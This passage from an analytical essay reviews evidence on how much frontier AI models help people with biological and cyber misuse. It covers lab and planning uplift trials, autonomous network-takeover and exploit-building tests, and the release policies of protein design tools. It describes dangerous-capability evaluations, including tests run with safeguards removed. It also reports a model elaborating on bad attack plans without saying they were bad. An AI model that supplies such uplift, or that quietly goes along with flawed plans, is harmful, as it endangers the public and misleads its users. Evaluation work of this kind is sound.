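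The important differences among the other companies are in the conditions they set for taking a rival's models into account. To weaken its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival. Google takes other companies' models into account without such conditions. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's executives, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must all approve.

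Anthropic's earlier, stricter policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever others did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and colleagues fear a similar result from the opposite policy, because a company that measures itself against its rivals lets the least responsible one set the standard. Both fears are reasonable, and an individual company can't resolve them by choosing a better baseline. It can at least make its comparisons open to checking, but Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks explained how a company would assess a rival's capabilities or safeguards.

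## How much uplift have experiments found?

Researchers can test uplift in biology by giving a model to some people but not others and comparing their results. Models have helped beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer, but much less, if at all, with laboratory work. In cybersecurity, researchers have mostly tested what models can do on their own, so there is strong evidence of the models' capabilities but little direct evidence of how much they help people.

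### Beginners in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the main experiment, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but not AI, and the researchers blocked the AI summaries in search engines. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore used a pre-AI baseline and measured the help available to someone who had already got past the classifiers.

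Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the trial used a harmless virus from gene therapy. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants knew the goal of each task but got no instructions. The people who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

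The primary outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. The table gives the difference for each outcome, where positive numbers mean the AI group did better. The 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

| Outcome | Difference with AI (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
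|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | +4.2 | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Growing cells | +13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Producing the virus | +6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 | −5.6 to 13.4 |

People with AI did better on four of the five single tasks, but the uncertainty interval for every difference includes zero. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that gain was 17.2 points and statistically significant. This result is weak evidence on its own, because it is one of a dozen comparisons and excludes everyone who dropped out.

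The trial was also too small for work this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and practised forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. So few people in either group finished that the researchers calculate they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore can't exclude a modest effect, since the top of its interval is a doubling of the control group's success rate. But the interval does exclude the gains of 15 or 20 percentage points that the forecasters and researchers had expected.

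AI probably had a modest effect. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps. People with AI were ahead at 21 of these steps, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. These analyses deserve less weight than the primary outcome, because the researchers chose the pooled one after seeing the results and describe the others as exploratory, but people with AI did better in nearly all of them.

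The participants' conversations with the models suggest why the effect was not larger. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so although people with AI requested materials sooner, they were no more likely to request the right ones. Those who used the models most did not do significantly better than the rest. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

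### Why plans and laboratory work give different answers

Earlier studies assessed only written work. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI and at RAND, an American policy institute, tested whether people with a language model were better at finding information about biological threats or planning an attack than people with only the internet. Neither team found a statistically significant improvement.

Anthropic ran a planning trial in 2025 for Claude Opus 4. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Partly because of this trial, Anthropic could not rule out dangerous uplift, so it gave Opus 4 the stricter protections. The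 result reflects the trial's size as much as the model, because a trial with groups this small can seldom rule out much.

The clearest evidence of large uplift comes from tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

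Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues published in the same month, and both compared novices with AI access to an internet-only group. Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain in accuracy, while Hong and colleagues could not show any gain in their main result, which measured finished laboratory work. Besides the difference in what was measured, there are good reasons to expect a gap between the two results.

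The model can supply the finished answer to a computer task, but in a laboratory it can only give advice. The person still has to keep the cells free of contamination and notice when they look unhealthy. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn these skills better from watching a demonstration than from reading text.

Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory. A grader may take only a few marks off a plan for one wrong ingredient, but an experiment with the wrong ingredient fails, and a beginner may not know why. Help with one stage is wasted if nobody can complete the next. More than two-thirds of the people who had AI learned to grow cells, but only about one in twenty finished all three core tasks.

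Planning trials can also underestimate uplift, because someone who only writes a plan can't show the model a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. The laboratory trial left out work that a real attacker would have to do and that a written plan can cover, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate steps into one process.

### Newer models and trained biologists

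Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so its recent tests concentrate on trained biologists. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training had up to 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult but published piece of virology. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the work.

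The twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten with the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable, and the Mythos Preview group's average was more than twice that.

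Small groups make the finer comparisons unreliable. In an earlier round, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the group using its successor. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours, which may have helped, but with ten people in each group the difference could also be chance.

Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged none of the plans to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The model tended to elaborate on a bad idea without telling the user that it was bad.

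By September 2026, Anthropic was testing whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could make up for missing expertise. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included a plant disease specialist. Those two teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a plant disease specialist beat one of the teams with one on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team worked without it, so the exercise can't show whether they were right.

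The newest results come from the system card for Mythos 5.2, published in November, whose main findings Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work without the model, up from 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants on one task and 14 of 16 on another said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

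If the graders are right, Mythos 5.2 lets people do in two days what would otherwise take three weeks. But the graders had to estimate what somebody could have done without the model, and people are not very good at such estimates. Over the eight weeks of the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while participants who had it became less convinced that it did. A control group of biologists with the same 16 hours and no model would provide much better evidence.

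Expert ratings have also risen less than the estimated savings in time. Anthropic asks specialists to work with each model and rate its help from 0 (no better than a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Biologists gave both Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5.1 in September a median rating of 2, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Mythos 5.1 still made errors of scale and presented guesses as established figures, and users who knew enough to challenge it were more likely to catch these mistakes.

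This last finding matters for deciding whom to restrict. If only a trained person can correct the model, it may help a small expert team more than a larger number of beginners, which supports Anthropic's growing concern with skilled attackers. The evidence is still thin, since most of these exercises involved about a dozen people and Anthropic organised them all. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 card, reasonably asks for more tests with human participants and for independent risk assessments.

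### What a model can do alone in a simulated attack

Cybersecurity researchers can test a model much more cheaply, because it can attack a simulated computer network without human help. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done the best-known independent tests. In one kind, called capture the flag, the model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

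Real intrusions require many steps in the right order, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete takeover takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

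AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, this difference could easily be chance. The newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, so this result is better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

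These simulations are easier than real attacks. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The network has no active defenders and lacks the usual defensive software, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it is inside, but that these tests don't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A criminal would also have to choose a victim, turn the access into money and avoid arrest.

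The tests may understate the danger because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached the limit. An attacker with a larger budget could presumably get further.

None of these tests measures uplift, because no person attempts the attack without the model. A rough estimate is still possible. A beginner would almost never take over the simulated network unaided, so if a beginner could start the model and leave it to work, nearly all its successes would count as uplift. An expert who would have succeeded anyway mostly saves time. But the estimate for beginners assumes that they get as much from a model as professional testers do, and the biology results suggest otherwise. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. The gap between beginners and professionals may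 shrink as models need less guidance.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then build an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to do something forbidden. Mythos Preview's advantage over earlier models is much clearer in building exploits than in finding flaws. The research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026).

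In the CyberGym test, a model is given a description of a known flaw and must write code that makes the program crash. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 74% of 1,507 flaws. Mythos Preview came close to the highest achievable score, which Epoch AI puts at no more than 95% because some descriptions are too vague. But crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. In Anthropic's own tests, earlier models could rarely build an exploit that let them run any code on the target, while Mythos Preview often could, even with very little information about the flaw.

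On another test, which requires complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released publicly after Mythos Preview, succeeded 16.6% of the time. Mythos 5 reached 36.7%, consistent with Anthropic's judgment that it is only modestly better than Mythos Preview at such work.

Epoch AI built an index from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain, but it is most likely substantial.

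### Was Mythos Preview better than models already available?

The comparison with other models matters because Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview on the ground that its abilities were unusually dangerous. The best-known sceptic is the security expert Bruce Schneier. In April, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called it unclear how much of an advance the new models were. In May, Schneier pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that AISI had found the two models comparable and that anyone could use GPT-5.5. In June, he wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models was "just not true".

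The comparison with GPT-5.5 was fair at the time, since its 3 takeovers in 10 attempts matched the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. But Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used an internal version weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. Several of the tests were also too easy for both models to show which was better. Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 on newer, harder tests of exploit building.

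Schneier's doubts also drew on work by AISLE, a company that uses AI to hunt for flaws in open-source software. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap open-weight models recovered much of the analysis behind the flaws Anthropic had showcased. According to AISLE's summary, quoted in the forum post *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, all eight models the company tested detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Another model recovered the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system.

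These models had a different task from Mythos Preview. AISLE first isolated the relevant code, so the models didn't have to search a whole operating system for it. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that the models were given a description of the kind of flaw to look for, and hints about it.

The code-security company Semgrep tested how much this help mattered in *Needles and haystacks*. At first, none of the other models correctly identified the flaw. When Semgrep narrowed the search to the single function that contained it, the models came closer, but they found it reliably only when the prompt explained how that flaw worked. Semgrep and AISLE both sell security tools, so neither is disinterested, but Semgrep's experiment is closer to the work that attackers and defenders actually do.

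The search is hard largely because of false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and only one contains a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but also flags 5% of the harmless functions will report about 500 false flaws along with the real one. A model that also recognises the flaw but flags only 0.1% of the harmless functions will report about 10 false ones. Both would get full marks in a test that showed them only the flawed function. A reply to the *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* post makes this point about AISLE's models and argues that an expert would have to do a great deal of checking to get similar results from them. Mythos Preview can often do the checking itself by writing a working exploit, which proves that the flaw is real.

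Schneier's view has better support from a test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had already checked its code with several AI tools. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and that curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, flaws than the earlier tools. Since curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, there may have been little left to find. Even so, this is one of the few cases in which Mythos Preview was tried on real code that other AI tools had already searched.

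Evidence from Anthropic's partners looks more impressive but is harder to interpret. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, so they were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment of giving several models the same unfamiliar code and budget, with no hints, and counting both real flaws and false alarms.

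Schneier was therefore right to doubt that Mythos Preview had been shown to find far more flaws than its rivals, but he had no good basis for saying that it was no better at finding them. His objection is also wrong for building exploits, where there is strong evidence that Mythos Preview is better. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, despite its title, notes that the people who tried to replicate Anthropic's examples did not dispute the model's overall performance.

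The criticism weakens Fort's test more than his broader argument. He holds that the advantage lies less in the model itself than in the system of software and expertise that directs it to the right code and checks its answers. A skilled group could build such a system around a cheap open model, and AISLE had already reported 15 flaws in the encryption software OpenSSL and five in curl. If he is right, withholding Mythos Preview hindered skilled attackers less than unskilled ones, who could not have built the system themselves.

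### Using the results to decide on a release

The cybersecurity evidence supports a narrower limit than refusing all help with hacking. The case for restricting help with building exploits was much stronger than for restricting help with finding flaws, which older models could already do well and which has great value for defenders. The distinction is imperfect because defenders also use exploits to confirm that a flaw is real.

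The biology evidence is less useful for judging a new release because it goes out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Companies had newer models by then and have released several generations since, so a company can't use the trial as evidence that a model of late 2026 gives beginners little help. A company that, like Anthropic, releases three versions of its best model between June and November also can't easily repeat an eight-week trial for each one. Cybersecurity results go out of date at least as fast. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

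Companies will therefore go on relying mainly on written exercises, which take days. These exercises would be more informative if companies also ran a laboratory trial on the same model, even once a year, to learn how much of an improvement in written procedures carries over to laboratory work. Nobody yet knows whether halving the critical failures in a written procedure would double the chance of success in the laboratory or barely change it.

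Most of the biology trials also tested models with some or all of their safeguards removed. That is the right way to find out how dangerous an ability is, but the public product may be much safer. To judge that product, a company also has to know how often attackers get past its safeguards. It should test the exact version it plans to release, as the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview shows.

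These trials don't measure how many attackers there are or how much harm each successful attack would cause. A company must still estimate both to calculate the expected harm from a given uplift.

A result can only guide a company's decision if the company has said beforehand what result would change it. Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told Axios (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*) that the company would not launch a model that reached a critical level of capability without appropriate protections, and that none had reached it by July 2026. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what higher score would have crossed it. He also doubts that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. Anthropic did set a number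 for its virology trial, an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures. It could also set numbers for the working days saved and the feasibility scores, and publish them before the next model is ready.

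## Are specialised science models more dangerous than general chatbots?

The biology trials described so far tested general chatbots, but scientists also use AI models built for narrower jobs, such as predicting the shape of a protein or designing a new one. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) calls these models biological design tools and distinguishes their risks from those of chatbots. Chatbots make existing knowledge easier for unskilled people to use, so in the formula for expected harm they mainly increase the number of attackers and their chance of success. Design tools mainly increase the harm per success, because they help experts create things that nobody could make before and so raise the worst harm those experts could do.

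Sandbrink illustrates the danger of chatbots with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist, a virologist with a doctorate, had written procedures for one important step but couldn't carry it out. An AI assistant might have helped him find his mistake.

The fear about design tools is that they could help someone make a pathogen worse than any in nature. Sandbrink thought an attack with such a pathogen was unlikely, because very few people would want to carry it out and designing the pathogen would take great skill, time and resources. Governments might be more interested. The United States left its biological weapons out of its war plans in the 1960s because they had a short shelf life and could harm friendly troops. If AI made such weapons more predictable, states might want them again. Sandbrink described all these risks as still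 largely speculative.

### What design tools do, and what they leave to the user

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. RFdiffusion, an open tool from the University of Washington, can use the shape of a target, such as a protein on a cancer cell, to propose the shape of a small new protein that might bind to it. A second program then proposes an amino acid sequence that should fold into that shape. Genome models estimate the effect of changes to DNA and write new DNA. Chemical tools propose molecules with the properties a user asks for.

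All of these tools produce computer files. The user still has to choose a sensible target, decide which of many candidates to test, order the DNA, make the protein and measure whether it does anything. Many designs fail when tested. Biohub (2026), a nonprofit that makes some of the leading open tools, reported that 36–88% of its small designed proteins bound to their targets in the laboratory, depending on the target, but only 15–29% of its antibody-based ones did. Binding is also an early step. When AlphaFold 3 appeared, the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe pointed out that a better structure doesn't lead directly to a drug, or show whether a drug will be toxic or survive in the body. Turning a harmful design into a working weapon would involve similar difficulties.

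In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) explain DeepMind's view that people need scientific expertise to use such narrow models effectively. In May 2024 they knew of no credible report that anyone had tried to cause harm with a biological design model. They also reported that some biosecurity practitioners argue attackers have much easier options, such as existing toxins. On this evidence, a design tool alone is of little use to an unskilled person, who would still have to do the kind of laboratory work that most of the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues failed at.

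### How developers have released these tools

The best-known warning about a chemical tool came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company whose software proposes new medicines and normally avoids toxic molecules. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had invited the company to speak at a conference about how people could misuse drug-discovery AI. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues then made the software look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) notes that nobody made any of the molecules, so the predictions were untested.

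The team published the result to warn other companies, but shared details of the method only with the journal's reviewers. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that the editor and reviewers then cut even more, and asks whether the paper should have been published at all. It remains available without those details, but withholding them probably gave limited protection because, as the team acknowledged, its software resembled open-source programs that anyone could get. For published models in general, the team recommended access through a programming interface, with code and data available on request.

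von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents without AI's help. That is a good point about the baseline. Someone able to make a nerve agent doesn't need a new one, and someone unable to make one gains little from a list of 40,000. The experiment showed how easily a user could turn a medical tool to harmful ends, but not that anyone could carry out an attack they couldn't have carried out before.

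DeepMind's stated reason for restricting AlphaFold 3 was partly commercial. After consulting more than 50 experts, Griffin and colleagues concluded that the model was safe to release and added no material risk compared with other readily available structure predictors. DeepMind still launched it in May 2024 only as a free website for non-commercial use. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reports that the company wanted to balance access for researchers against its commercial interests. Isomorphic Labs, a related company, was using the model to develop drugs, and the website did not let outsiders test how proteins would behave with potential drugs of their own.

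Biosecurity was raised mainly by the journal *Nature*, which had published the AlphaFold3 paper without the code. Its editor-in-chief mentioned biosecurity as one of the things the journal considers in such cases. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that DeepMind never explicitly gave this as a reason for limiting access. DeepMind ran a narrow trial of screening users' requests on the website, but described it as preparation for more powerful future models.

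DeepMind's restrictions on AlphaFold 3 hindered research. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, users could at first run only 10 predictions a day, later 20, which was enough to study one protein but not to compare thousands. Without the code and weights, researchers also could not check DeepMind's claims or find where the model fails. More than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter, and a group at Columbia University began rebuilding the model from its published description.

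DeepMind promised to release AlphaFold 3 within six months and did so on 11 November 2024. Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* confirms that the release included the code and weights for academic use. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* reports that only non-commercial organisations, or people working on their behalf, may use the weights, a restriction that protects a business more than the public.

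Two other developers published weights but tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of them. In June 2024 EvolutionaryScale, an American company, released ESM3, a language model trained on proteins instead of text. It let people download a small version for non-commercial use and kept the larger versions on its own service. It removed viral sequences and certain toxins from the small version's training data to make the model less useful for designing them. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a Californian research nonprofit, released Evo 2, which was trained on DNA from all domains of life. The institute left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, because it feared that someone might use the model to design dangerous ones. It published the weights, the code and the remaining data. Both the small ESM3 and Evo 2 are still available to download.

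OpenAI restricted access to GPT‑Rosalind itself. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a language model for biology and drug discovery that can read papers, plan experiments and operate scientific software, so it combines Sandbrink's two classes. OpenAI wanted to give scientists these abilities while guarding against biological misuse, so in April it admitted only vetted business customers in the United States. It later extended access to selected developers of biological defences and to government partners, as announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Since 11 September 2026, eligible organisations anywhere can apply.

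OpenAI restricted GPT-Rosalind, but anyone can use its free plugin, which connects the company's ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. GPT-Rosalind's measured advantage over those models was fairly small. It beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 kinds of research task in one test. In a later test about real laboratory procedures, OpenAI reported a score of 63.2% for GPT-Rosalind and 55.8% for the general GPT-5.5. These scores don't measure what each model refuses to do, and refusals may matter more to a biologist than a small difference in accuracy.

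### Does leaving out dangerous data work?

The omission from Evo 2's training data had the intended effect on the model as released, whose predictions about proteins from human viruses were little better than chance. Refusals would be a poor alternative for Evo 2 because it completes sequences instead of answering questions. Missing knowledge is one of the few safeguards that stay with every copy of a model and don't require anyone to monitor the user.

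Leaving data out of training also limits every legitimate user. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how researchers used protein language models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how the virus would escape immunity and to speed up vaccine development. A model without data on human viruses would be much less useful for such work. It would also be less useful for gene therapy, which often uses adeno-associated virus for delivery. That virus is not known to cause disease, but Evo 2's rule excludes it because it infects people. A hosted service can make an exception for a vaccine laboratory, but a developer that omits data has to train another model.

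Arc limited the damage by choosing carefully which viruses to exclude. It kept those that infect only bacteria. Doctors hope to use these viruses against antibiotic-resistant infections. A rule excluding all viruses would have been simpler but more damaging.

Further training can restore at least some of the missing ability, so omission is more a delay for capable users than a permanent barrier. It is probably more effective against people who can download a model but not retrain it. But these people were never the main worry with design tools, because they would also struggle to use the results.

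In a survey published in 2025, Epoch AI found that only 3% of 375 biological AI models had any safeguards. The number of tools is also growing quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

The 3% figure overstates the problem, because many biological models do jobs with little potential for harm and may need no safeguards. The riskier tools matter more. A 2025 index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two British research organisations, found that about three-fifths of the tools it rated most vulnerable to misuse were fully open.

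The leading developers still favour openness. In May 2026 Biohub made a new protein language model, trained on about 2.8 billion sequences, freely available to researchers everywhere. It did the same with ESMFold2, which predicts structures and helps design proteins. Biohub's head of science had previously led the work on ESM3. The announcement does not mention biosecurity, though Biohub may still have taken precautions.

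### General models catch up

Sandbrink expected the division between chatbots and design tools to become less clear. Chatbots might operate the tools for people who couldn't use them, help those people turn designs into physical materials, or eventually become better designers than the specialised models. By late 2026 there was good evidence that general models could operate the tools, and some evidence that they could compete with the specialised models at design.

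The clearest case of a general model outperforming specialised ones is the viral shell test that Anthropic gave Mythos 5. The test used unpublished candidates from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Mythos-class models did better than sophisticated protein language models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task and they used only biological reasoning.

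This result is striking but narrow. Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting. A dangerous virus would depend on much more complex traits, and the result doesn't show that a general model can predict those. It does suggest that developers can't keep knowledge about viruses out of AI by removing sequences from specialised models, since a general model can also learn from the scientific literature.

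OpenAI tested its models on protein design instead of prediction. Its paper *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports laboratory evidence that the models' designs bound to all five targets tested. GPT-6.2 worked out the shapes of small proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound, compared with 19% in the original RFdiffusion paper. The two percentages come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough.

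GPT-6.2 also relied on specialist models to supply the amino acid sequences and choose which designs to test, so the experiment did not show a general model doing the whole job. Success varied by target too, with one accounting for 18 of the 35 successful designs and another for just one.

In a computer test of designing a protein around a fixed piece of structure, OpenAI's strongest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, against 27.8% for the specialised model RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, reports that GPT-6.2 scored 93% at predicting how small molecules fit onto proteins, where the specialised DiffDock-L scored 50%. But OpenAI's models were weak at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence, which is AlphaFold's main job, and OpenAI warned that memorised answers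 may have raised some of the scores. General models have therefore overtaken some specialised tools on some tasks but haven't replaced them.

A general model can use a specialised design tool instead of replacing it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 protein design software and had it work without human help. The model chose where on each target a new protein should bind, picked and ran the programs, and recovered when something failed. Anthropic found that it matched or beat skilled human operators, and nine of the 14 targets yielded strong candidates for drug design.

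In a related exercise, independent laboratories made and tested proteins designed with Claude. Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies involved, found that 354 of 1,320 designs (26.8%) bound to their targets, with at least one success on 14 of 15 targets. The comparison between the restricted Mythos Preview and the public Claude Opus 4.8 matters most for release decisions. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that when the models designed for all the targets in one session, Mythos Preview had a success rate of 26.7% and Opus 4.8 had 22.6%.

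That difference would hardly matter to a competent laboratory. If each design from a given model had the same independent chance of success, a team would have to test 10 designs from Mythos Preview, or 12 from Opus 4.8, for a 95% chance that at least one would bind. Real success rates vary widely between targets, so these numbers only show how small the gap is. At launch, Fable 5 redirected most biology requests to Opus 4.8. The redirection therefore took away little of this skill, although Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards against requests related to weapons.

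General models can also rebuild specialised tools. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, describes tests of an OpenAI model from June 2026 with the company's biological filters switched off. The model did very well at reproducing published biological AI tools and designing proteins. SecureBio had found an earlier model's results on similar practical tasks strong but less conclusive.

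### Does restricting the specialised tool still help?

How much danger a specialised model adds depends on how an attacker would do the work without it. An expert who wants a protein design tool can already download several. Restricting a slightly better one denies that expert very little, while it may seriously hinder thousands of legitimate scientists, as the first months of AlphaFold 3 showed. Restriction makes more sense for a tool that is much better than the open ones at something dangerous, especially if its ability comes from experimental data that nobody else has. A rival can copy a published method, and a general model may be able to rebuild it from the paper, but neither can easily reproduce years of unpublished measurements.

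For people without that expertise, it is now more important to restrict the general model. They could always download RFdiffusion, but they couldn't choose a target, run the software or recover from its errors. Mythos 5 can do all of this for them. Open tools that were of little use to beginners become more dangerous when a capable general model can operate them. A company can still control what its hosted model does with these tools, but its safeguards then have to cover the model's work with biological software as well as its answers to biological questions.

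In 2023, specialised design tools could make the worst possible harm more severe, while chatbots could mainly explain what people already knew. A general model that can design proteins and run specialised software may now both increase the number of people able to attempt something dangerous and extend what experts can achieve. I don't consider this proven for weapons with any current model, because the strongest results come from medical tasks, and designing a protein that binds to a target is far simpler than making a pathogen.

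 The case for caution rests on how quickly general models have moved from explaining biology to doing parts of it.

Controls on laboratory supplies apply whichever model an attacker used. Sandbrink recommended requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, because physically making almost any biological design requires synthetic DNA. He also warned that checking orders for resemblance to known dangers would become less reliable as AI designs moved further from anything in nature, so screening software would have to predict what a sequence does. The structure predictors that DeepMind and Biohub opened to researchers could help with that.

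## Which models have been withheld, and why?

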